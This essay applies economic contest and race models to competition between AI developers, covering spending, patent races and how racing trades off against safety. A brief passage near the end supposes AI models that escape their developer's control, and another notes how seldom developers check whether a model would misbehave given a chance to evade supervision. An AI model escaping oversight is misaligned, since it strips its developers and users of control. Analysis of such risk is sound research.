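Companies can also spend money on repeated attempts. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's *Search Contests* (2026), each rival pays a fixed cost per attempt, stops when it has a good enough result, and wins if that result is the best. The paper mentions AI labs tuning their models' designs as a similar case, though a good model can earn money without being the best. Suppose four labs compete for $10 billion and each attempt costs $100 million. Each lab continues until it finds a design in the top 4 percent, which takes 25 attempts on average. Each lab then spends an average of $2.5 billion, so their combined spending again equals the whole prize. If the labs can make only a limited number of attempts, they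 keep some profit, so a shortage of chips could leave them better off as a group.

It is an extreme case for rivals to spend, between them, as much as the prize is worth. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that they spend less than that when a series of separate battles decides the winner, as long as a finite number of battles could be enough to decide it. Competition in AI, with one model release after another, looks more like a series of battles than a single auction.

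Companies that misjudge their chances can still spend more than the prize is worth. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study rivals who overestimate the effect of their own spending. Mild overconfidence makes them spend more, but extreme overconfidence makes them spend less, presumably because each thinks a small effort will be enough. Overconfidence at any level draws more rivals into the contest.

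### Races against time

Patent-race models also include the date of the discovery. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), the first company to make the discovery wins the prize. A company that spends more on research tends to make it sooner, but the exact date is random.

Suppose each of four companies makes the discovery at a rate of 10 percent a year. On average, the first success comes after two and a half years. If one company doubles its rate, the average wait falls to two years, and that company's chance of being first rises from 25 to 40 percent. With a prize of $10 billion and an interest rate of 5 percent, its expected winnings rise by about $1.4 billion. Its three rivals together lose about $1.2 billion, so the industry gains only $0.2 billion from the earlier discovery.

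Economists call this effect on rivals "business stealing." If the extra research costs $1 billion, the company still does it, even though the industry as a whole loses $0.8 billion. Loury concludes that each company spends too much and that too many companies enter. As more companies enter, each spends less, but the discovery comes sooner.

That verdict is based only on the companies' gains, but customers also benefit from getting a better product sooner. In a model of competing AI developers from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), developers release new products less often than would be best for developers and customers combined. If a release costs 0.6 percent of annual revenue, they make four releases a year when six would be best. So without the risk of disaster, it is unclear whether an AI race would waste money overall.

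### Rivals who give up

In Loury's model and a similar one by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), past research has no effect on a company's chance of success today. No company can pull ahead, so they all compete to the end. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues instead assume that past research improves a company's chance of success. They also assume that the race is profitable for one company but not for two that both stay in until the discovery.

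Under these conditions, a head start of a single day can end the competition. The leader will be the first to have enough experience to profit from continuing even against a rival. From then on it will never quit, and the follower would lose money by staying. The follower foresees this, so it drops out at the start, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's.

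The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. It can do so when the research has several stages, because it may still be the first to complete a later one, or when companies learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Companies then compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower drops out once it is too far behind.

John Vickers and Christopher Harris studied how far behind a company can fall before it is too far back to stay in the race. In *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), Vickers explains that this depends on how much each company values the prize, how patient it is, how efficient its research is and how far it has left to go. In a related model, the prize goes to the first company to get a certain number of steps ahead. Both companies work hardest when they are close and slow down markedly once one has a lead, which makes the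 leader very likely to win.

The leading AI companies are nearly level, which is when these theories predict the fiercest competition. But companies further back have not given up. New training methods give them a chance to overtake the leaders, copying is cheap, and a model six months behind can still earn money.

### Teams that want to win more than they want profit

All these rivals are trying to make money, but some AI developers may care more about being first and stop increasing their spending only when they would expect a loss. Suppose a team that spends x against a rival's y succeeds with probability ax/(b+x+y). Here a is the highest chance of success the team's technology allows, and b measures how hard AGI is to build.

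In an example with a prize of $10 trillion and a b of $2 trillion, a is 80 percent for the stronger of two teams and 60 percent for the weaker. The stronger team breaks even on average if it spends $6 trillion, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning. Against that spending, the weaker team would expect to get back less than 75 cents for each dollar it spent, so it stays out. In general, only the team with the best combination of technology and costs takes part, along with any that tie with it.

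If the stronger team wanted profit instead, it would spend less, and its rival could compete. In the example, the stronger team would spend $1.5 trillion, while the weaker team, still determined to win, would spend $2.5 trillion. So the number of competitors depends on what the leader wants as well as on how strong it is.

A government could shrink this contest by taxing the winner. A 50 percent tax would cut the stronger team's spending from $6 trillion to $2 trillion, and at 75 percent neither team would compete. A lower rate for a safer AGI would reward care. The tax would need agreement between countries, or the race might move to wherever the rate was lowest. Governments could also reduce the prize by refusing to grant patents on an AGI's inventions. Or they could buy AGI under public contracts that set safety conditions and bring the teams together. A second prize for useful AI that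 falls short of AGI is riskier, because in this contest it increases investment and makes AGI more likely.

### When the prize has no limit

In Tullock's contest, spending rises in proportion to the prize. If AGI were worth $1,260 trillion, the present value of the world's wage bill at a 5 percent discount rate, four equal companies would want to spend a total of $945 trillion, or about eight years of world output. The formula gives infinite spending for an infinite prize, but the companies would run out of money, chips or electricity long before that.

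Once companies are spending all they can raise, a larger prize doesn't increase their spending. Che and Gale (1997) consider such budget limits in *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained*. If each of the four companies can raise no more than $500 billion, each spends $500 billion whether the prize is $10 trillion or $1,000 trillion, so it hardly matters for spending whether AGI's returns are unlimited or merely huge. Budget limits also make it harder to slow the race by taxing the prize, because a tax would have to take more than 73 percent of the $10 trillion before any company chose to spend less than it could raise.

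Investors lend more when they expect a bigger prize, though, so finance is not a fixed limit. Chips and power are firmer limits in the short run. If chip factories can't expand this year and every company doubles its budget for chips, the price doubles and each company gets as many as before.

### What the companies spend

Most of the money goes into data centres, and most of it comes from a few very large technology companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) dates the start of the surge to 2023, when Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft substantially increased their investment in AI. According to Tom's Hardware, these four (using figures for Google's parent company, Alphabet) spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment of all kinds in 2025. Their plans for 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending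 spree* (October 2026). *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that about three quarters of such spending is for AI, which would be about $555 billion of the $740 billion.

The four companies' spending of $555 billion a year is less than a belief in AGI would justify. At that rate, they would need more than 13 years to spend the $7.5 trillion in the worked example. By the same calculation, four equal rivals would spend $555 billion if the prize were only $740 billion. Either the companies' boards don't expect anything like a $10 trillion prize, or they doubt that money alone will win it, or the companies can't raise more.

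There is good evidence that some AI companies are close to their financial limits. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares Google's 2025 cash flow of $165 billion with its plan at the time to invest $185 billion in AI in 2026, which put it under pressure to borrow. Fortune's October figure for Alphabet was higher, at up to $205 billion. The paper likens AI companies to students who borrow for ever more education to outdo each other, and predicts that most of the companies will not earn the money back.

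But a company that fails to build AGI first can still rent out its data centres or use them to run its own products. Only the spending it could never recover counts as a stake in the contest, and nobody has measured how much that is.

### Other reasons to build

Ordinary demand could explain much of the construction. Anthropic's fast growth and its expensive short-notice computing contracts suggest that capacity was scarce. A cloud company with such customers waiting would build data centres even if it had no interest in AGI.

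*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a test of whether such building pays. Each year, revenue from AI must cover the running costs, the cost of capital and the investment divided by the years the equipment lasts. If capital costs 8 percent and the equipment lasts five years, the $555 billion needs about $155 billion a year before any running costs. If the equipment lasts three years, that rises to about $230 billion. Even the lower figure is more than the $110 billion that Azhar estimated customers outside China had spent on generative AI in a year, and that spending also had to pay for earlier data centres. Demand would have to keep growing fast, as it has been.

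Some of the spending is defensive, and the prize is keeping a business that already exists. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* points out that a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers, but that investing can also lose money if the new capacity earns too little. Vickers discusses why established companies may spend more than newcomers. Suppose a monopoly earns $100 billion, and a successful newcomer would leave each company with $40 billion. The newcomer would gain $40 billion by winning, while the incumbent would lose $60 billion if the newcomer won, so the incumbent is willing to spend more.

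AI developers may also find it easier to raise money than they should. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes circular financing, in which a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends much of the money on the cloud company's computers. An ordinary investor would press the developer to keep its computing bill down, but the cloud company earns revenue from that bill. If it invests $10 billion and gets $8 billion back in sales, those sales make demand look stronger than outside customers alone would.

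Apple has made no comparable jump in spending. It may not believe in the prize, or it may think it can buy good AI from others. It could also be one of the weaker rivals that contest theory predicts will stay out. Its restraint is some evidence against the idea that every large technology company feels forced to race.

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Over October and November, an index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St.

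Share prices can fall even when the prize is enormous, because companies may spend so much trying to win it that investors expect thin profits. But much of that money goes to chip makers, whose shares should do well if investors expect the race to continue. The fall in chip shares fits better with investors expecting spending to slow. If finance limits the race, more expensive capital should reduce the companies' budgets for 2027. A company that can pay from its own profits, and thinks the winner will take everything, has much less reason to cut back.

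## How racing draws resources away from safety

A developer has a limited number of chips, engineers and months, and those it uses to get ahead are not available for making its system safe. How much safety rivals give up for speed depends on how close they are in the race, how much they mind losing and how much a precaution slows them down.

### A score that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams of fixed capability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AGI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster in which every team loses everything. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the disaster could be something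 less than extinction, such as an accident that leads to a complete ban on the technology.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AGI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AGI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. A company that only wants money has an enmity of 1 if the runner-up earns nothing, and close to 0 if the runner-up can soon catch up and earn nearly as much as the winner.

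Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.6. If both take every precaution, the stronger team wins without a disaster and gets 1, while the weaker team gets 0.4. But the weaker team can overtake by lowering its safety level to just under 0.7. It then has almost a 70 percent chance of getting 1, which is better than a certain 0.4. The stronger team has to cut its precautions to get back in front, and the weaker team responds with another cut.

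The cuts stop when overtaking is no longer worth the danger. If the stronger team's safety level is s, the weaker team has to go below s − 0.3 to overtake, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − 0.3. If it stays behind, it expects 0.4s. These are equal when s is 0.5, so the stronger team settles there. The weaker team settles at 0.2, where it would win if the stronger team became any more careful. The stronger team builds AGI, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. The expected payoffs are 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.2 for the weaker team, half of what each would have had with full precautions.

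In general, the winner's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, a lead of 0.6 would have made the stronger team perfectly safe. If the teams were equally capable, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain.

### More teams and more enmity

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Full safety slows a team by an amount equal to the whole gap in speed between the best and worst possible teams when µ is 1, and half that gap when µ is 2.

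Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ points, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50 percent and five teams choose 20 percent. Safety is lower with five teams because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AGI.

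If a team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by e, as in the example. The table shows the average chance of disaster calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
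| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is less likely when enmity is lower or safety slows teams less. Extra teams usually make it more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and safety slows teams only a little. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take chances in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

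Nobody knows how to measure µ or e for a real AI company, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also gives each team a fixed capability and a single choice, and assumes that every team understands the danger correctly. The risk can be high even when no developer is reckless, since each team in the example would much prefer that every team choose full safety.

### When knowing more makes matters worse

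The risk in the table is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Once teams know their own capability, the strong ones use part of their advantage to be safer. This brings all the scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in precautions, and every team has a stronger reason to cut them. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about what a given amount of computing can achieve.

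Publishing every team's capability can raise or lower the risk. If capabilities are secret, a race is dangerous when every team is weak, because the winner will have taken risks with safety. If they are public, a race is dangerous when the two best teams are close in capability. Doubling µ makes it about half as likely that two teams are within a given distance of each other, but only a quarter as likely that both are below a given level. Publishing capabilities is therefore safer than secrecy in the table's first row, where µ is 1, but more dangerous in the third row, where µ is 2.

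The prediction that equally capable teams take no precautions is hard to reconcile with today's AI industry. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had almost the same scores on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, and all three employ safety researchers. The model may exaggerate the danger because luck plays no part in who wins. In the worked example, the weaker team can guarantee a win by cutting its safety level far enough.

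*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to a race between two states. Its decisiveness parameter, m, is a form of contest sensitivity. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57 percent of the time when m is 1 and 95 percent of the time when m is 10. In the model, two states that know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1, which is perfectly safe. With enmity at 1, they choose a safety level of 1 when m is 2, 0.5 when m is 4 and 0.1 when m is 20. A close race is therefore dangerous mainly when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

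Luck also affects whether secrecy helps. In one of their examples, publishing both states' capabilities reduces the risk when m is below 6 and increases it when m is above 6. Publishing stops a weak state from gambling on a race it can't win, but it also lets close rivals learn that they are close. The second effect becomes more important as decisiveness (m) rises. If AI research became predictable enough for the largest computing budget to win almost every time, publishing capabilities could increase the risk.

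Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force had privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information about Soviet capability might have prevented the rush. When the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its capability by launching Sputnik, the first satellite, the United States was close behind. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, but he made it urgent after the launch.

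These cases show that beliefs about a rival can change how fast a country moves. They are weaker evidence that racing reduces safety, because neither shows the country giving up a specific precaution.

The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately, and they greatly increased spending. The United States went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness.

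But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased spending and secrecy anyway. The project's scientists had calculated that the atmosphere was very unlikely to catch fire, so they hadn't simply ignored the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the race, so rivalry may have started the haste but can't fully explain why the haste continued.

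Their basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. But AI companies test and release many systems before anyone reaches AGI, so a company that eventually loses could cause one too. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 1, and neither state knows its own capability, each state chooses half the safety level it would in the basic model, such as 30 percent instead of 60. Each state gets only half the benefit of its own precautions, but they slow it down just as much.

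A careful state also becomes less careful when its rival takes more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy would choose a lower safety level when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The same reasoning applies to a cautious company that faces a reckless one.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources, such as money and computing power, between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

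A simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose an industry has $90 billion to spend, and each company's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AGI is safe equals the fraction of its budget spent on safety, and the losers get nothing. If two companies have $45 billion each, they each do best to spend $15 billion on speed and $30 billion on safety. If five companies have $18 billion each, they each do best to spend $8 billion on speed and $10 billion on safety. Going from two companies to five therefore raises total spending on speed from $30 billion to $40 billion, and the chance of disaster from 33 to 44 percent.

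A company that starts with a smaller chance of winning gains proportionally more from extra speed. By doubling its spending on speed, one of two equal companies can raise its chance from 50 to 67 percent, while one of five can raise its chance from 20 to 33 percent, a larger proportional increase.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which each expects to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI, but races anyway. Suppose AGI is worth $10 trillion to the winner, a disaster would cost each company $4 trillion, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. With three equal companies, each expects to win $2 trillion and lose $1.6 trillion, a net gain of $0.4 trillion. With five, each expects to win only $1.2 trillion, a net loss of $0.4 trillion. A company that dropped out would still expect to lose $1.6 trillion if the others carried on at the same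 risk, so it keeps racing.

In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, Dziuda concludes that such companies "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could help explain why some heads of AI companies publicly warn about AI while spending billions of dollars developing it. Another possible explanation is that they think their own company would be more careful than the others.

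When every company gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. Its chance of causing a disaster falls if the number of companies is below the critical number, because they put enough of the extra resources into safety, and rises if the number is above it. One plausible reason is that when AGI is near, a company expecting to profit from it has more to protect, while a company expecting to lose has a worse future ahead and so risks less by gambling on a win. Limiting computing power, as some have proposed, could therefore make a race between a few companies more dangerous.

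### The safety tax

How strongly safety and speed compete depends on the safety tax, the speed or performance a developer gives up to make its system safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include it in a model where developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A X^α p^(−θ)

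X is the computing power the developer devotes to safety, and p is its system's performance. A measures how productive safety work is, and α measures how much extra computing helps safety. θ (theta) measures how much harder a better system is to make safe. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer devotes more computing to safety. Performance also improves with computing, at a rate given by another exponent, β.

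Suppose a developer has a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of three to one. Computing then gets cheaper, so the developer buys four times as much and divides it in the same proportions as before. If α and β are both one half, performance doubles. With θ at 0, the odds of avoiding disaster rise to six to one, an 86 percent chance. With θ at 1, they stay at three to one, and with θ at 2, they fall to three to two, a 60 percent chance.

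When the developers are identical, cheaper computing therefore makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues found that this rule held throughout a large set of numerical examples, but they did not prove it in general. Their explanation of why more resources could help or harm safety differs from that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. An industry with only two developers could still become more dangerous if better systems were much harder to control.

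Nobody has a good estimate of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety improves with computing than on how performance does. They cite evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models got larger, but that evidence is from 2022, and a chatbot that refuses harmful requests is very different from an AGI that stays under control. A developer may also overestimate how productive safety work is, in which case it will spend too little on it even without a rival.

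θ can even be negative, so that better performance makes a system safer. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they drove well but often crashed. Even for these cars, however, the safety tax depends on the decision. Better sensors and software can improve both performance and safety. Letting the car drive itself in cities as well as on motorways makes it more useful, but the manufacturer then has to do more to keep it equally safe.

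Racing can also make AI less safe when the safety budget stays the same. In Gan's model, a racing lab uses 50 percent of its computing for research on more capable AI, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. A lab that speeds up takes computing from its customers and keeps the safety share the same, but its safety researchers then have fewer months to learn how to control each new system before it arrives. Losing a few months matters because, in the model, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent.

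Gan also tests raising the safety share of computing from 5 to 25 percent. If every lab did this but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. If the labs instead kept the 5 percent share and all slowed to the pace that was best for them as a group, it would fall to 4.1 percent. Both results depend on Gan's assumptions that half of what safety researchers learn at the 5 percent share requires no dedicated computing, and that quadrupling the computing only doubles the rest. Under these assumptions, five times the computing makes researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast. A larger safety share would achieve much more if computing could replace time spent thinking more effectively.

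*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes this assumption further by having safety research advance at a fixed rate that companies can't change, so they can reduce the danger only by slowing down. The truth is probably between this and a model where companies can buy more safety. With more computing, researchers can run thousands of tests on a model, but they can't immediately learn how it will behave after six months of use.

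### Safety that buyers will pay for

Customers often want safer products, so competition can increase spending on safety as well as reduce it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that develops an AI system and several competing firms that use it. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use an AI chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a holiday, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for more safety training to make such mistakes rarer.

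A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can serve more customers and take some of them from its rivals. This business stealing, which makes AI labs hurry in a patent race, here gives each agency a reason to spend more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profits. Suppose there are five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the amount of safety training data halves the accidents that training can prevent. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency then uses about 50 percent more safety data than if all five had agreed on the most profitable amount.

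Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than firms that coordinate to maximise profit, but more competition doesn't always improve safety. With the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five reduces the safety data each one uses by about 17 percent. Each agency has fewer customers, so preventing one accident per thousand conversations saves it less money.

The AI developer has weaker incentives to invest in safety than the agencies do. Its safety training can benefit all of them, but it bargains with each one over the price and receives only part of the gain. It may therefore spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, and each agency then has to correct some of the same faults itself. As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay the developer more for safer AI, but they have no way to do so because they negotiate separately. This is a problem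 for the race argument's critics, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are in the developer's position when they sell to other firms.

Tsoy's model covers only less serious errors, not catastrophic risks, and assumes that more safety training doesn't make the AI less useful. The model therefore shows how customers can reward safety when the safety tax is small, but not whether the tax is small for AGI.

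Buyers will pay to avoid a danger that they can notice, that harms their own business and that they can trace to a particular product. Wrong answers, offensive replies and leaked customer data often meet all three conditions. A bank can test two chatbots on a thousand customer questions and pay more for the one that makes fewer mistakes.

Buyers have less reason to pay for safety when most of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. A software company, for example, gains little from an AI model that refuses to help criminals attack someone else's network. It may prefer a model with fewer restrictions, because safeguards against attackers sometimes block legitimate security work.

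Rare disasters are even harder to price. Suppose one AI model has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control in a given year, and another has a 0.1 percent chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but both would probably work well all year, and customers would have no complaints about either.

Some research on controlling AI should still attract customers. A company that lets an AI agent manage its files wants one that follows instructions and reports its mistakes, and it will notice if the agent deletes the wrong folder. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to work on obedience and honesty in everyday tasks, but much less of one to find out whether a model would still behave well if it had a chance to escape supervision. If checking takes three months, the developer loses three months of sales and possibly its lead, and customers may not be able to tell a checked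 model from an unchecked one.

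## Why rivals may keep racing when a disaster would hit them all

Even when a disaster would ruin every developer, how strong a reason each has to slow down depends largely on what it expects its rivals to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the problem to two countries that each choose once whether to hold back or accelerate. Accelerating means moving faster and doing less to reduce the risks. One of the countries will build AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c, which represents the extra risk of disaster.

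Suppose A is 100 and B is 20. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 25 percent chance of being first, and two countries that make the same choice have equal chances. The table shows what one country can expect when the loss from disaster is 10 and when it is 30.

| This country | Cost 10, rival holds back | Cost 10, rival accelerates | Cost 30, rival holds back | Cost 30, rival accelerates |
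|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerates | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, each country does best by doing what its rival does, so both holding back and both accelerating are Nash equilibria. This is a coordination game, because the countries' problem is to reach the better equilibrium together.

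The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the loss from the disaster is greater than the value of a head start. In the example, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 25 percentage points. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the head start is worth 20. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where x is the chance that the slower country still gets there first, A and B are the values of being first and second, and c is the loss from the disaster.

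A larger disaster also means that a country needs less trust in its rival to justify holding back. Once the loss from a disaster, c, is above 20, these payoffs imply that a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than 20/c. That threshold is 67 percent when the loss is 30 and 10 percent when it is 200.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers are consistent with either a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, because players in both prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In a coordination game, a company would stay paused once it saw that the others had stopped, while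 in a prisoner's dilemma it would go back to racing.

### When the countries choose again and again

Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In this version, the countries can keep holding back even in a prisoner's dilemma if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does.

This example uses the disaster loss of 10 and ignores any profits from lesser AI along the way. A country that cheats gains its head start, worth 20, only if AGI arrives in that round. Both countries accelerate after that round, so the cheater is certain to lose 10. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, cheating gains 4 on average and loses 10. If the chance is 60 percent, cheating gains 12 on average, and the threat of acceleration no longer deters it.

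This suggests that restraint is easiest while AGI is far away. But if both countries can foresee the round in which the threat will stop working, restraint is hard to sustain before then too. Each expects the other to accelerate in that round regardless, so neither can use the threat to deter the other in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to the round before that. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help the countries cooperate.

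A more important assumption is that one country's haste causes all the danger and a second country's haste adds nothing to it. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because joining in makes the danger no worse. Suppose instead that each country that accelerates adds a separate harm of 30. Against an accelerating rival, a country would then get 10 by holding back and 0 by joining in, so it should hold back whatever its rival does. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the countries might choose differently if two fast programmes were more dangerous than one.

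### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race that is already under way. In Tan's model, the player that deploys AGI first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

Follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

V is the value of a working AGI, and q is the chance that it works as intended. S is the follower's share of the value, D is what each player loses in a disaster, and I is the cost of deployment, which only the leader pays. The term (1 − q)D is the same in both lines because the leader's failure hurts both players equally, so the term cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)q), however large D may be.

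If the chance of success is 0.8, the deployment cost is 1, the loss from a disaster is 50 and the follower gets nothing, leading beats following once AGI is worth more than 1.25. But the leader expects a profit only if AGI is worth more than 13.75, because its expected gain has to cover an expected disaster loss of 10 as well as the deployment cost. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

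If AGI is worth 10, for example, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 10, so both would rather lead. If the disaster loss is ten times larger, the leader expects to lose 93 and the follower 100. Deployment is then a worse bet, but leading is still better by 7, so neither player has less reason to be first. The suicide region now covers AGI values from 1.25 to 126.25.

Even a leader that waited until it expected a profit would deploy too early for the two players as a group. The leader breaks even when AGI is worth 13.75, but the follower then expects to lose 10. AGI would have to be worth at least 26.25 for the two players combined to break even.

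The disaster loss cancels only if both players would be equally careful. Tan also considers a player who thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's only 70 percent. With a disaster loss of 50, letting the rival go first adds 5 to the expected damage. That is more than the deployment cost, so this player would want to deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. A larger disaster loss would make it more eager to deploy first. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has presented his company as a safer alternative to its rivals. They can't all be right, but believing it is enough to give each of them a reason to race.

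The effect also works in reverse, although Tan doesn't pursue this. A player who thinks its rival has a 90 percent chance of success would not want to lead until AGI was worth 7.5.

### The possibility that both wait

Tan compares leading with following, but both players could also choose not to deploy for now. If AGI is worth 10, the leader expects to lose 3, while each player gets zero if neither deploys. Waiting may improve the odds, since Tan assumes that more time spent on safety research raises the chance of success. At a learning rate of 0.8 a year, the chance of success is 55 percent after one year, 80 percent after two and 91 percent after three. After a third year, the leader would expect a profit of about 3.6 from the same AGI.

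A player's best choice therefore depends on how likely its rival is to deploy if the player waits. With a disaster loss of 50, the expected loss is 3 from leading and 10 from following, so waiting is better if the rival is less than 30 percent likely to deploy. With a disaster loss of 500, the expected losses are 93 and 100, so waiting is better if that likelihood is below 93 percent. The size of the disaster matters a great deal after all, unless each player is practically certain that the other is about to deploy.

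Tan replies that the game Abraham and colleagues describe takes place before the race starts, when restraint is still possible. Once the race is on, Tan argues, each side should take the other's acceleration as given. But this assumes the rival's chance of deploying is close to 100 percent, which is most of what the argument was supposed to show. The rival would also expect to lose 3 by going first, and it may be hoping for a reason to wait.

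Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much this assumption matters. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike expects to survive, because the threat of retaliation deters the other side. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, so a more destructive war makes it less willing to strike. With the numbers above, its threshold would be 13.75, not 1.25. Nuclear war would also be a disaster for both sides, so a shared loss makes a race unstoppable only if each player also believes that nothing it does will hold the other back.

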